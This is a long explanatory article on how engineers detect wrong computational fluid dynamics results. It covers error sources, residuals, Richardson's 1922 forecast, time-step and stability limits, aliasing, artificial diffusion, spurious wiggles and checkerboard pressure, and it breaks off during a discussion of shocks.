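# How engineers judge whether a computed fluid flow is physically wrong, and what this offers for judging AI-generated results

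## What a flow simulation computes and how it can be wrong

Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) solves the equations of fluid motion approximately on a computer. Engineers use it to estimate the drag of an aircraft, the cooling of an engine or the wind load on a tower, often before they are built. A CFD program computes velocity and pressure throughout a region of fluid, and engineers usually view the results as coloured pictures. These pictures look much the same whether the numbers are accurate or badly wrong, so engineers have had to develop other ways to check the results. Machine-learning models now predict flows too, and language models set up and run simulations, but the problem of judging a computed flow is much older than either.

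### The calculation

The Navier–Stokes equations come from three conservation laws and a rule for how the fluid resists shearing. Mass neither appears nor vanishes. Momentum changes only when a force acts, and in a fluid the forces are mainly pressure, friction and gravity. Energy moves and changes form, but its total stays the same. The equations have exact solutions only for a handful of simple flows, so engineers approximate the rest.

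Suppose, for example, that water runs at 1 metre per second through a straight pipe 10 metres long and 50 millimetres wide, and an engineer choosing a pump wants to know the pressure loss from one end to the other. The figures for this pipe, here and below, are invented for illustration. The pressure loss is the quantity of interest, the number the engineer runs the simulation to obtain.

The program fills the inside of the pipe with small cells, say 500,000 of them, which together make up the grid, or mesh. It then applies each conservation law to each cell as a piece of bookkeeping:

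change per second of the amount in the cell = inflow − outflow + whatever forces or sources add

What leaves one cell enters its neighbour, so the program has to solve for all the cells together. Each cell has three velocity components and a pressure, which gives the pipe two million unknowns. Temperature would add a fifth unknown per cell and require the energy equation, but the engineer can leave it out for cold water in a short pipe. Pressure is harder to solve for because no conservation law gives it directly when the fluid's density is constant. OpenFOAMWiki's *OpenFOAM guide/The SIMPLE algorithm in OpenFOAM*, written for users of a free CFD program, shows a common remedy, which is to combine the mass and momentum equations into an extra equation for pressure.

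The engineer makes the calculation specific to this pipe by setting boundary conditions, which fix what happens at the edges: water enters at 1 metre per second, sticks to the wall, and leaves at a set pressure. If the flow changes with time, as when somebody shuts a valve, the program advances in short time steps and solves for every cell again at each step.

The equations are also nonlinear, since the velocity carries momentum and so appears multiplied by itself. The program therefore starts from a guess and corrects it over and over. After each pass it puts the current numbers back into the equations and measures how far the two sides differ. That mismatch is the residual. In Ansys' *Monitoring Solution Convergence*, a manual page for the commercial program Fluent, the balance for a cell P has the form

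a_P φ_P = Σ a_nb φ_nb + b

where φ is the unknown (one velocity component, say), the a's are coefficients, the sum runs over the neighbouring cells, and b collects sources and boundary conditions. Fluent adds up the mismatch over all cells and scales it by a measure of how much φ flows through the region. With its convergence check switched on, the run stops by itself once every scaled residual is below its threshold, by default 0.001 for most equations and 0.000001 for energy.

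At 1 metre per second the flow in the pipe is turbulent, with eddies of every size from nearly the full width of the pipe down to a fraction of a millimetre. Filling the pipe with cells a tenth of a millimetre across would take about 20 billion of them. Direct numerical simulation (DNS) uses roughly that many cells to compute every eddy. Large-eddy simulation (LES) computes the big eddies and uses an approximate rule, called a turbulence model, for the small ones. The Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes equations (RANS) describe only the average flow, and a turbulence model approximates the effect of all the eddies.

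Most everyday engineering uses RANS because it takes less computation than the alternatives. Even at a 2017 workshop on predicting the flow over aircraft with flaps and slats extended, only one entrant presented a hybrid of RANS and LES, according to the *CFD Vision 2030 Roadmap 2020 Report*. Many more entries for the next workshop were to simulate how the flow changes over time.

### Where the errors enter

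*Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Oberkampf and Trucano, 2002), a review from Sandia National Laboratories, lists five sources of error in the numerical solution: cells that are too large, time steps that are too long, too few iterations, rounding, and programming mistakes. *A Summary of Industrial Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification Procedures in Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Yeo, 2020) adds the physical model and the user, and all seven sources can affect the pipe simulation.

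The engineer can make a mistake before the run starts, by entering the wrong viscosity or specifying a smooth wall when the real one is rusty. The program then computes the flow for the wrong fluid or pipe, though it may do so accurately.

A programmer may have put a wrong sign in the wall friction term. Such mistakes often crash the run or produce absurd results, and then someone fixes them. Yeo describes a worse kind, the dormant fault, which does no visible harm until a user runs a case outside the range of earlier tests.

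Rounding error occurs because a computer stores a limited number of digits. Single precision keeps about seven, so it holds a pressure near 100,000 pascals to roughly a hundredth of a pascal. That error is harmless if the pressure drop along the pipe is 2,100 pascals, but serious if the drop is 0.05 pascals. Rounding also limits how far the residual can fall. According to Ansys, it can fall by up to six orders of magnitude in single precision and twelve in double precision.

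Iterative error is the error left when the program stops correcting its solution too soon. Computing it directly would require the exact solution, so engineers use the residual instead, as CFD Direct's *How are residuals calculated in OpenFOAM?* explains. The residual is an imperfect substitute, because the same residual can accompany a small error in one problem and a large error in another.

Discretisation error is the difference between the exact solution of the equations and the exact solution of their discretised form on the chosen grid and time step. In the pipe, the water's speed climbs from zero at the wall to most of its full value within about a millimetre. A cell 5 millimetres wide stores only one velocity for that whole stretch. Unless the engineer adds a special rule for the cells along the wall, the computed friction will be wrong, and so will the pressure loss. According to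 Yeo, discretisation error is usually the largest numerical error and the hardest to estimate, and engineers commonly keep iterative error at least one or two orders of magnitude below it. They estimate discretisation error by repeating the run on finer grids.

Model error would remain even if the equations were solved perfectly, because the equations themselves describe nature imperfectly. Engineers usually suspect the turbulence model first. A University of Illinois course handout cites NASA's view that turbulence models are among the most uncertain parts of a code, along with the advice to run several and see how much the results change. A straight pipe is easier to model than a sharp bend or a sudden widening, because people tune turbulence models using flows much like those in straight pipes.

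Finally, an engineer can misread the output of a correct simulation. The equations in the OpenFOAMWiki guide use pressure divided by density, a common choice when density is constant. For water, a pressure loss of 2,100 pascals then appears as 2.1, and an engineer who takes that figure for pascals will order a pump about a thousand times too weak.

### Verification and validation

In CFD, verification and validation are different tests, though people use the words as synonyms in ordinary speech. Verification tests whether the program solves the chosen equations correctly and accurately enough. Validation tests by experiment whether those equations describe the real flow well enough for a stated use. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) set the formal definitions in 1998, and the NPARC Alliance's *Glossary of Verification and Validation Terms*, on NASA's website, reproduces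 them. The glossary defines validation as determining "the degree to which a model is an accurate representation of the real world" for the model's intended uses. A model can therefore be valid for choosing a pump but not for predicting noise.

Oberkampf and Trucano describe verification as mainly a matter of mathematics and validation as mainly a matter of physics. In *Application of FUN3D and CFL3D to the Third Workshop on CFD Uncertainty Analysis*, Rumsey and Thomas ran two NASA codes on a case of each kind. For verification, they used a problem with a known exact solution and expected the computed answer to approach it as the grid became finer. For validation, they compared the results with an experiment and warned that flaws in the turbulence model and in the measurements, which a finer grid cannot correct, might prevent close agreement.

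Oberkampf and Trucano think that neither verification nor validation can ever be finished, because one failure shows that a code is wrong but no number of successes shows that it is right. They liken verification to building a legal case from accumulated evidence. They also report the opposing view of Patrick Roache, who compares verifying a code to proving a theorem. In his view, verification can be completed for a fixed version of the code but has to start again when anybody changes it. This view is appealing partly because a contract can more easily require a "verified code" if verification has an end. Both sides agree that validation and the checking of individual calculations are ongoing.

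Verification has to come first because errors can cancel. Oberkampf and Trucano split the gap between nature and computation into four terms, E1 to E4, each the difference between one value and the next. With invented figures for the pipe:

| Value | Pressure loss (Pa) | Value above minus this one |
|---|---|---|
| True loss in the real pipe | 2,100 | |
| Measured loss | 2,120 | E1 = −20 |
| Exact solution of the chosen equations | 1,980 | E2 = +140 |
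| Solution as cells and time steps shrink towards zero | 1,980 | E3 = 0 |
| Number the program printed | 2,110 | E4 = −130 |

The printed number is within half a per cent of the measurement, and many engineers would call the simulation validated. Yet the model is off by 140 pascals and the numerical solution by 130 the other way. If the engineer refines the grid, the agreement gets worse. If the water runs faster, both errors will change, and there is no reason to expect them to go on cancelling. (E3 is zero here by assumption. Oberkampf and Trucano caution that for complicated flows it is hard to show that a finer and finer grid leads to the right solution at all.)

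Engineers sometimes produce this kind of agreement on purpose through calibration, which means adjusting constants in the turbulence model until the simulation matches the experiment. Oberkampf and Trucano consider calibration fully defensible once someone has shown that the numerical errors are small, but only weakly defensible when the grid is known to be too coarse. The NPARC Alliance's *Overview of CFD Verification and Validation* describes a more respectable use of cancellation, in which engineers simulate an existing design and a modified one, then add only the computed difference to the known performance of the existing design. Taking the difference removes part of the error common to both runs.

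### Error and uncertainty

Engineers often use these words interchangeably too. Oberkampf and Trucano follow the AIAA in using "error" only for a deficiency that does not come from lack of knowledge and that somebody could recognise on examination. They call an error acknowledged when the engineer knows about it and has left it in, like the coarse grid in the pipe. An unacknowledged error is a blunder, like the mistyped viscosity, and there is no straightforward way to bound it. Oberkampf and Trucano observe that ordinary users are very good at finding mistakes in codes, so Yeo's claim that unacknowledged errors "cannot be found or removed" seems too strong.

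Engineers distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance, and they usually describe it with a probability distribution. For example, the pump feeding the pipe delivers slightly more on some days than on others, and further study won't change that. When the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, it is called epistemic. If nobody has measured how rough the pipe wall is, measuring it would reduce this uncertainty.

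The choice of turbulence model is hard to classify as either error or uncertainty. Oberkampf and Trucano suggest a rule for such cases. If engineers can clearly rank the plausible models by accuracy, choosing a worse one is an acknowledged error. If they cannot, the choice contributes uncertainty.

As Yeo recounts, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) instead took its definitions from the science of measurement, where an error is a value minus the true value, and an uncertainty describes a range meant to contain an error of unknown size and sign. Under both the AIAA and ASME definitions, the coarse grid in the pipe causes an error, whether or not anyone knows how big it is, but an ASME engineer would also state an uncertainty for it.

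### Two meanings of "physically wrong"

A result can be physically wrong because it breaks a law that the equations contain. If 1.96 kilograms of water enter the pipe each second and 1.90 leave, in a steady flow with no leak, the computed field has lost 3 per cent of the water. An engineer can reject this result without an experiment. NPARC Alliance's *Examining Solution Consistency* gives this test for a closed duct. It also states that low-speed flow over a closed body should have zero drag. That is true only if the equations leave out friction, so the engineer has to know which laws the equations contain.

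A result can also satisfy all of those laws and still differ from the real flow. If an engineer simulates a rusty pipe as a smooth one, mass and momentum will balance, but the computed pressure loss will be too low. Only information from outside the calculation, such as a pressure gauge reading or an inspection of the pipe wall, can reveal the error.

Discretisation error fits neither description neatly. Many programs balance mass exactly in every cell, whatever its size, so a solution on a coarse grid can pass the test at the two ends of the pipe and still give a pressure loss far from that of the exact solution of the equations. The mass balance must hold in a correct solution, but it is weak evidence that the computed pressure loss is accurate.

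A simulation can run to completion with either kind of error. Oberkampf and Trucano write that when much depends on the result, people fear inaccurate answers more than obvious failures, because an inaccurate answer can be so hard to recognise. NASA's *Convergence Monitoring*, a guide to its flow program Wind-US, explains that by default the program prints "converged" for a block of the grid once the largest residual there has dropped by four orders of magnitude. If the starting guess was poor, the first residuals are huge, and they can drop that far while the solution still needs many more iterations. The program could therefore print "converged" for the simulated pipe in which 3 per cent of the water disappears.

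Engineers can't reliably tell from a picture of the flow whether the solution has settled. Altair's *Convergence Sensitivity* describes a computed flow that separates from a surface and rejoins it further along. The picture hardly changes after step 20 of the solution, but the distance at which the flow rejoins the surface, which is the number an engineer would want, keeps changing until step 42.

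More iterations would not help with the rusty pipe either. The engineer can reduce the residual to the limit set by rounding error and refine the grid until the computed pressure loss settles at 2,100 pascals, while a gauge on the real pipe reads 3,500. Ansys' *Equation Residual*, which covers another of the company's programs, CFX, explains that a residual of zero means the numbers satisfy the program's equations exactly, but those equations only approximate the physics.

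## Early failures and the first numerical tests, 1922 to 1966

In 1922 the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson published a weather forecast that he had calculated by hand from the equations of fluid motion. He had done the calculation in France during the First World War, between trips carrying wounded soldiers. The forecast was for 20 May 1910, because that day had the fullest set of observations he knew of.

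Richardson (1922), in *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*, divided the air over central Europe into columns about 200 kilometres across and five layers deep. For two points in Germany he computed how quickly the winds, pressure and moisture were changing, and multiplied those rates by six hours. The computed air pressure at the ground in Bavaria rose by 145 millibars, about a seventh of normal air pressure, while the measured pressure hardly changed.

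### Why the forecast failed

Richardson called the result a "glaring error" and looked for its cause. He had already worked every sum twice. He considered whether the balloon measurements of the wind were bad, his columns were too wide, or he had introduced the error when he estimated winds at his regularly spaced points from scattered stations. He tested the last idea by skipping the estimation and calculating the flow of air into a triangle formed by the stations at Hamburg, Strasbourg and Vienna. The calculated pressure inside the triangle still rose by about 60 hectopascals in six hours. He concluded that the wind data were at fault and that smoothing the starting data would probably cure the problem.

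He was partly right. In *Richardson's forecast*, a chapter of a 2006 book, the Irish meteorologist Peter Lynch describes repeating the calculation by computer from the same starting values. The program reproduced the 145 hectopascals almost exactly. Lynch found slips in Richardson's arithmetic, but they made no significant difference.

Richardson's forecast failed because his starting winds and pressures were out of balance. Large weather systems change slowly because large effects nearly cancel. Pressure differences push the air one way, and the Coriolis force, which comes from the Earth's rotation, pushes it almost equally hard the other way. Air that flows into a column at one height usually flows out at another. In Richardson's data, air flowed into all five layers at once, and in the top two layers the pressure and Coriolis forces on the eastward wind pointed in the same direction. Lynch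 estimates that a 10 per cent error in one wind component can make the computed pressure change about a hundred times too large.

Such an imbalance sets off gravity waves, in which gravity pulls displaced air back towards its resting level and the air overshoots, as water does in sea waves. These waves make the pressure rise and fall quickly. Richardson had in effect calculated the rate of change during a steep rise and assumed that the pressure would keep rising at that rate for six hours.

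Lynch filtered the winds and pressures together to remove the fast waves. Smoothing only the winds until no air piled up anywhere would not have been enough, because the pressures would still have been out of balance with them and the pile-up would soon have returned. *The Origins of Computer Weather Prediction and Climate Modeling* reports that, after filtering, the computed change in surface pressure over six hours fell to less than 1 hectopascal. According to a 2007 American Scientist review of Lynch's book, the filter changes the observed values only slightly. The smaller pressure change is strong evidence for Lynch's diagnosis, because he changed only the starting data and kept Richardson's method.

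Richardson's starting data contained no single number as plainly wrong as a mistyped viscosity, and a colleague checking the measurements one at a time might have passed them all. Barometer readings showed that his result was wrong. A rough idea of how fast pressure normally changes would have shown this too. Lynch puts the normal rate at about a third of a hectopascal per hour, and Richardson calculated 24.

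The Austrian meteorologist Max Margules had already shown in 1904 that computing pressure changes from the inflow of air could give ridiculous results. The Meteorological Office in London had his paper in its library by March 1905, eight years before Richardson joined the staff, but Lynch finds no reason to think that Richardson ever read it.

### How long a time step can be

Some people have blamed numerical instability, the runaway growth of errors from one time step to the next, but American Scientist points out that it cannot explain the failure because Richardson never took a second step. His six-hour step was far too long and would have ruined the forecast if he had carried on, but Lynch (2004), in the conference talk *Richardson's Forecast*, says that it did not affect the initial rates of change.

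Six years after Richardson's book, Courant, Friedrichs and Lewy (1928) published the limit on the time step that he had broken. In *On the Partial Difference Equations of Mathematical Physics*, they studied what happens when arithmetic on a grid replaces the equations of physics. The limit follows from a short argument about how fast a disturbance can travel.

A simple flow program divides space into a row of cells, each of width Δx, and computes the new value in each cell from the old values in that cell and its two immediate neighbours. Engineers call such a method explicit. In one time step Δt, a change in one cell can spread only to the cells next to it, so nothing in the computation travels faster than one cell per step.

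In the real fluid, a pressure disturbance travels at the speed of sound, c, relative to the fluid, while the fluid itself moves at speed u. The fastest signal therefore covers a distance (|u| + c)Δt during the step. Suppose this is more than one cell. Then the true new value in a cell depends partly on fluid two or more cells away, which the program did not use. An engineer could change the flow over there, and the true answer would change while the computed one stayed the same. No formula restricted to the three cells can get around this, however clever it is. So the step has to satisfy

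(|u| + c) Δt / Δx ≤ 1

The quantity on the left is the Courant number. For air moving at 100 metres per second, with sound at 340 metres per second and cells 1 centimetre wide, the longest allowed time step is 0.01 / 440 seconds, or about 23 microseconds. Simulating one second of this flow takes about 44,000 steps. Halving the cell width in all three directions gives eight times as many cells and also halves the allowed step, so the simulation takes sixteen times as much computation.

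Programs can avoid the limit with an implicit method, which solves for the new values in all the cells together, so a change anywhere can affect every cell within one step. Each step then takes more computation, and a very long step may be stable but inaccurate.

Richardson's equations excluded most sound waves but kept gravity waves, the fastest of which travel at roughly 300 metres per second. Such a wave covers about 6,500 kilometres in his six-hour time step, but his columns were only 200 kilometres wide. A safe step would have been around ten minutes, about the time the wave takes to cross one column. In *Richardson's Forecast* (2022), an essay for the centenary of Richardson's book, Lynch argues that taking many tiny steps from the original data would have given pressures that fluctuated around a reasonable average. Balancing the data removes the fluctuations, but the step must still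 be short because the equations allow fast waves.

When meteorologists met at Princeton in 1946 to plan the first computer forecasts, they discussed Richardson's failure at length. The short time step might require more computation than the planned machine could manage, and nobody could measure winds well enough to compute the inflow of air. Jule Charney, who soon led the project's meteorologists, avoided both problems by simplifying the equations to eliminate gravity waves. In 1950 his team ran four 24-hour forecasts on ENIAC, an early electronic computer. Lynch writes that each took about 24 hours to compute and that the large-scale patterns reasonably resembled the real weather.

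### Von Neumann's test for growing errors

Keeping the Courant number below 1 is necessary for an explicit method of this kind, but it does not guarantee a stable run. In the 1940s John von Neumann, the mathematician who started the Princeton project, devised a sharper test that can show on paper that a method is unstable before anyone runs it.

The simplest example is advection, in which a fluid carries something along, such as a patch of dye, at a steady speed a. The exact solution just moves the patch without changing its shape. An obvious way to compute this is to step forward in time and estimate the slope of the dye concentration q from the cells on either side:

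q_new(j) = q(j) − (C/2) [q(j+1) − q(j−1)]

Here j numbers the cells and C = aΔt/Δx is the Courant number. Nothing in the formula looks suspicious.

Von Neumann's method is to break any pattern on the grid, including the pattern of errors, into waves of different lengths. Because the equation is linear, each wave evolves without affecting the others, and it is enough to work out what one time step does to each. Let θ be the angle by which a wave advances from one cell to the next, so that a wave four cells long has θ = 90 degrees. Putting the wave q(j) = e^(ijθ) into the formula, where the i in the exponent is the square root of −1, multiplies it at every step by

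G = 1 − iC sin θ, with size |G| = √(1 + C² sin² θ)

The size of G should be 1, since the true wave neither grows nor shrinks, but here it exceeds 1 for almost every wave. At C = 0.5, well within the limit of Courant and his colleagues, the four-cell wave grows fastest, by a factor of √1.25, or 1.118, per step. After 200 steps, it is about five billion times its original size. A single-precision rounding error in the seventh digit would by then be about 500 times as large as the dye concentration.

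Shorter steps help less than one would hope. With C = 0.1 the program needs 1,000 steps to cover the same time, and the worst wave still grows about 145-fold. A better cure is to take the slope only from the side the fluid comes from:

q_new(j) = (1 − C) q(j) + C q(j−1)

For C between 0 and 1, each new value is a weighted average of two old values, so it cannot exceed the largest old value, and errors cannot grow without bound. If C is greater than 1, the first weight becomes negative and this guarantee no longer holds, which is the Courant limit again.

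Von Neumann's test is exact only for linear equations with constant coefficients and no boundaries. Engineers apply it to harder problems by treating the flow speed as constant near each cell. The result is often a good guide to stability but does not prove it.

### When a stable method gives the right answer

Stability means only that errors stay bounded. Engineers also want the computed answer to approach the exact one as the grid is refined, a property called convergence. Convergence is hard to check directly because for most problems nobody has the exact answer.

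Lax and Richtmyer (1956), in *Survey of the Stability of Linear Finite Difference Equations*, set out what is now usually called the Lax equivalence theorem. The theorem applies to a linear problem that starts from known conditions and is well posed, meaning that it has a single solution and that small changes in the starting data cause only limited changes in that solution. A method is consistent if its grid equations approach the original equations as the cells and time steps shrink. For such a problem, a consistent method converges if and only if it is stable.

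The reason stability is enough is fairly simple. At each step a consistent method makes a small new error, at most Δt times some quantity e that shrinks to zero as the grid and step are refined. If the method is stable, later steps can multiply that error by no more than a fixed factor K. A run covering a time T has T/Δt steps, so the total error is at most

(T/Δt) × K × (e Δt) = K T e

and this goes to zero along with e. Without stability there is no fixed K, and taking more steps can make the errors grow faster than refinement shrinks them.

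This result was very useful because consistency and stability can both be checked with algebra. But it covers only linear problems, and the Navier–Stokes equations are nonlinear. For flows with shock waves, a method can converge to a wrong answer as the grid is refined unless it has the right conservation form. The theorem also describes the limit of an infinitely fine grid, which no computer can reach. An engineer with one grid of 500,000 cells learns from it that finer grids would eventually do better, but not how far off the present answer is. Before the war, Richardson had developed a method of estimating that error from more than one grid, which engineers still use. The theorem also has no bearing on model error.

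### A month of weather that fell apart

The American meteorologist Norman Phillips encountered the nonlinear problem in the first long simulation of the atmosphere's general circulation, which he published in 1956. He started with a smooth west-east flow and small random disturbances, and, as Lynch describes, a wave about 6,000 kilometres long grew out of them. Its exchanges of energy agreed well qualitatively with those of real weather systems. Von Neumann was so impressed that he organised a conference on the work.

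After about a month of simulated weather, the computation broke down. The flow split into ragged patterns only a few cells across, and its energy rose without a physical source. Phillips explained this in 1959 by an effect called aliasing.

A grid cannot represent a wave shorter than two cells, but the nonlinear terms keep producing such waves, because multiplying two waves together can give one shorter than either. At the grid points, a wave that is too short has the same values as some longer wave, so the program treats it as the longer one.

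A wave three cells long shows how this can go wrong. Its values at successive grid points are 1, −0.5, −0.5, repeating, and their squares are 1, 0.25, 0.25. Mathematically, the squared wave is a constant, 0.5, plus half a wave that is 1.5 cells long. But at the grid points, 0.5 plus half of the original three-cell wave gives the same values. So a three-cell wave multiplied by itself can produce more of itself, and in a long run this false feedback can keep adding energy to the shortest waves. Von Neumann's test doesn't detect this growth because it follows each wave separately, and the growth comes from waves interacting. A shorter time step doesn't remove it either, since the error comes from the grid spacing.

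Phillips found that he could suppress the growth by removing the shortest waves at intervals. Akio Arakawa, a Japanese meteorologist working in Los Angeles, preferred to prevent it. Two-dimensional flow without friction conserves its total kinetic energy and its enstrophy, which is half the square of the vorticity (the local rate of spin) added up over the whole flow. For the same energy, small eddies have much more enstrophy than large ones, so a flow that conserves both can't move much of its energy into the smallest eddies.

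Suppose all the energy begins in eddies of one size and can move only to eddies half or twice as wide. Halving the width quadruples the enstrophy per unit of energy, and doubling it divides the enstrophy by four. To keep total enstrophy unchanged, four units of energy must go to the larger eddies for every unit that goes to the smaller ones, so at most a fifth of the energy can reach the smaller size.

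The term that carries vorticity ζ around in such a flow can be written in three ways, using the stream function ψ, whose slopes give the velocity. In calculus they are identical:

- A: ψ_x ζ_y − ψ_y ζ_x
- B: (ψ ζ_y)_x − (ψ ζ_x)_y
- C: (ζ ψ_x)_y − (ζ ψ_y)_x

The subscripts stand for slopes in the x and y directions. On a grid, where differences between neighbouring points replace the slopes, the three versions are no longer equal, and each makes its own false contribution to the totals. Call the contributions of version A p for energy and q for enstrophy. If the flow repeats at the edges of the grid, rearranging the sums gives the rest:

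| Version | False change in energy | False change in enstrophy |
|---|---|---|
| A | p | q |
| B | −p | 0 |
| C | 0 | −q |
| Average of all three | 0 | 0 |

Arakawa published this average in 1966. Apart from small time-stepping errors, it keeps both totals fixed however rough the flow becomes. It let modellers run the nonlinear equations for long periods without the breakdown that had ended Phillips's simulation.

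### Stable runs with wrong answers

All this work made failures less likely, but it also removed a useful warning, since the absurd numbers from an unstable run make the failure obvious.

The averaging formula for the dye, for example, is consistent and, for C between 0 and 1, stable, so by the Lax theorem it converges. Yet at C = 0.5 it shrinks a wave four cells long to about a thousandth of its height in 20 steps, and a wave 40 cells long to 54 per cent of its height in 200 steps. In the exact solution, both waves travel unchanged. An engineer would see a smooth patch of dye spreading gently, as real dye does, and might well believe the result.

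Conserving energy doesn't guarantee a correct flow either. Methods that estimate slopes from the cells on both sides, as Arakawa's does, preserve the energy of a wave four cells long but move it at only 64 per cent of its true speed, even with very short time steps.

Agreement with a real event can also mislead people. After the ENIAC forecasts, the Princeton team simulated the severe storm of Thanksgiving Day 1950 with more detailed models, which divided the atmosphere into two or three levels. With some tuning, the models reproduced the storm's development reasonably well, and the team seemed to have solved the main problem of practical forecasting. According to Lynch, the success was something of a fluke. On other days the detailed models did consistently worse than the simple one-level model, and forecasters used the simple model when regular operations began in 1958.

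## Stable computations with false physics, 1970 to 1997

Stable computations can contain friction, ripples, shock waves or vortices that the original equations would never produce. Between about 1970 and 1997, engineers traced many of these false effects to particular formulas. A little algebra usually shows where they come from, but recognising them in a finished result can be much harder.

### Artificial diffusion

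Taking the slope of the dye concentration q from the side the fluid comes from, known as upwinding, keeps the run stable but blurs the dye. A Taylor series gives the amount. If the fluid moves to the right at speed u, the value one cell upstream is

q(j−1) = q − Δx q_x + (Δx²/2) q_xx − …

where q_x is the slope at cell j and q_xx is the curvature. The program's estimate of the slope is therefore

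[q(j) − q(j−1)] / Δx = q_x − (Δx/2) q_xx + …

Multiplying by u and moving the extra term to the other side shows what the program really solves when its time steps are short:

q_t + u q_x = (uΔx/2) q_xx

The exact equation has zero on the right. The new term has the same form as real diffusion, with a strength of uΔx/2. When the formula carries momentum instead of dye, the term acts as an extra viscosity. With longer time steps, its strength is multiplied by 1 − C, where C is the Courant number. At C = 1 the blur disappears, because the formula then moves the pattern exactly one cell per step. But the speed of a real flow varies from place to place, so a program can't keep C at 1 everywhere.

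For air blowing at 10 metres per second over cells 1 centimetre wide, the artificial viscosity is 0.05 square metres per second. This is over 3,000 times as large as the real viscosity of air, which is about 0.000015 square metres per second. Engineers compare a flow's momentum with its friction using the Reynolds number, which is speed times length divided by viscosity. Around an object 1 metre long, the real flow has a Reynolds number of about 670,000 and would normally be turbulent. The program computes something closer to a flow with a Reynolds number of 200, which would normally be smooth.

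The artificial viscosity makes wakes too thick and vortices fade too early, but the picture looks normal because real wakes also thicken and real vortices also fade. After a sharp edge between dyed and clear air travels a distance L straight across cells of width Δx, it blurs by about √(LΔx) to either side. With 1-centimetre cells, the edge blurs by 10 centimetres over 1 metre, while real diffusion at the strength of air's viscosity would blur it by less than 2 millimetres.

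A finer grid exposes the error, because real diffusion doesn't depend on cell size. But halving the cell size narrows the blur only from 10 centimetres to 7, and an engineer who expects a dramatic difference may conclude that the answer has settled. Doubling the viscosity in the input file is a quicker test. Here it would change the total viscosity by only 0.03 per cent, so the wake would look the same. An unchanged wake is only a hint of the error, since many turbulent flows really are insensitive to viscosity.

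The blurring also depends on the direction of the flow relative to the grid. A layer of dye that runs exactly along a row of cells keeps its sharp sides, because the formula adds no diffusion across the row. If the same layer crosses the grid diagonally, its sides blur. If an engineer turns the grid and the computed flow changes, the change comes from numerical error.

### The argument over wiggles

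Centred formulas, which use the cells on both sides, add no such viscosity. On a coarse grid they tend to produce ripples, which engineers call wiggles.

Suppose that fluid flows through a row of ten equal cells towards a warm porous screen. Its temperature is 0 where it enters and 1 at the screen, on a scale chosen for convenience. Heat spreads upstream from the screen by diffusion, with strength D, while the flow carries it back. The outcome on the grid depends on one number, P = uΔx/D, which compares the two effects over a single cell. Solving the centred equations gives temperatures whose successive differences multiply from one grid point to the next by

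r = (2 + P) / (2 − P)

If P is greater than 2, then r is negative and the temperatures alternate up and down. With P = 10, an invented figure, r is −1.5. The temperatures near the screen are then as follows:

| Cells upstream of the screen | Exact | Centred | Upwind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | −0.70 | 0.09 |
| 2 | almost 0 | 0.43 | 0.008 |
| 3 | almost 0 | −0.32 | 0.0008 |

Any engineer would reject the centred result, because fluid between an inlet at 0 and a screen at 1 can't cool to −0.70 by itself. The upwind result looks excellent, but an engineer who used its last two temperatures to estimate the heat leaving the screen would get far too low a figure. The exact temperature slope at the screen is 10 per cell width, and the upwind result gives 0.91, which is eleven times too small. The centred result gives 1.70, which is also badly wrong, but the engineer can tell from the impossible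 temperature of −0.70 that something is wrong.

In 1981 Gresho and Lee, of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, argued that engineers should not suppress wiggles, because they are a sign that the grid is too coarse to resolve some feature of the flow. They wanted engineers to use smaller cells where the flow changes quickly. Adding diffusion until the wiggles vanish removes the sign but leaves the grid too coarse.

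The case for upwinding was also improving. In a thesis that same year, Brooks (1981) developed a method that applies the upwind effect along the direction of flow, so that it doesn't blur a layer sideways. He also built the correction into the whole equation instead of adding extra diffusion to one term, and he argued that the method avoids the usual criticism of artificial diffusion. Choosing how much upwinding to add was still delicate. *An Analysis of Smoothing Effects of Upwinding Strategies for the Convection-Diffusion Equation* (2000) used exact formulas to work out how the amount affects the ripples and the accuracy in thin layers near a boundary.

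The example with the screen supports Gresho and Lee on the main point. In one dimension, engineers can choose the amount of upwinding so that the temperature at every grid point is exactly right. Even then, the last two temperatures are 0 and 1, and the slope estimated from them is ten times too small. The warm layer is about a tenth of a cell thick, so a straight line between two grid points cannot follow it, whatever formula is used. Engineers do have practical reasons to suppress wiggles, since a ripple that pushes a density below zero can stop the run, but they then need another way to tell that the grid is too coarse.

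### Checkerboard pressure

Pressure can alternate from cell to cell for a different reason. Suppose a program stores pressure and velocity at the centre of each cell and computes the pressure force from the two neighbours:

[p(j+1) − p(j−1)] / (2Δx)

If the pressures along a row of cells alternate between 100 and 0 pascals, the two neighbours of any cell have equal pressures, and the computed force is zero everywhere. Real water would rush out of the high-pressure cells, but in the simulation the pattern has no effect, so any amount of it can be added to a correct solution while the residuals fall to zero. In two dimensions the pattern looks like a chessboard. Finite-element programs, which represent the flow by simple functions on each cell, have related problems. Sani, Gresho and Lee examined these in *On the Spurious Pressures Generated by Certain GFEM Solutions* (1979).

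A chessboard pattern is easy to see in a plot of the stored values. But plotting software often averages neighbouring cells first, and the average of 100 and 0 is 50 everywhere, so the plot can look smooth. An engineer who then reads the pressure loss from one cell at each end of a pipe could be wrong by as much as 100 pascals, depending on which two cells they pick.

One remedy is to store the velocities on the faces between cells, so that the force on each face comes from the two cells it separates. This works well on rectangular grids but becomes awkward around complicated shapes. In 1983 Rhie and Chow found a way to keep everything at the cell centres. They changed the velocity that the program uses at each face when it balances the mass:

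u_face = average of u(j) and u(j+1) − d × { [p(j+1) − p(j)] / Δx − average of the slopes stored in the two cells }

Here d is a positive number taken from the momentum equation. For the chessboard, the slopes stored in the cells are zero, but the pressure difference across the face is 100 pascals, so the formula gives a flow out of every high-pressure cell into its neighbours. Mass then no longer balances, and the program has to remove the pattern to restore the balance. When the pressure varies smoothly, the two slopes in the braces nearly cancel, and the remainder shrinks fourfold each time the cell width is halved. Rhie and Chow's correction is itself a numerical error, chosen to be large only when the pressure alternates.

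### Shocks that move at the wrong speed

A shock wave is a sudden jump in pressure, density and speed, far thinner than any practical cell. The Burgers equation is the simplest equation that produces one, and it shows how a program can put a shock in the wrong place:

u_t + u u_x = 0

Each part of the pattern moves at its own speed u, so fast parts catch up with slow parts and form a jump. For smooth patterns, calculus allows another version:

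u_t + (u²/2)_x = 0

This is the conservation form. The total amount of u in a region changes only by what flows in and out, and the flow across any point is u²/2 per second.

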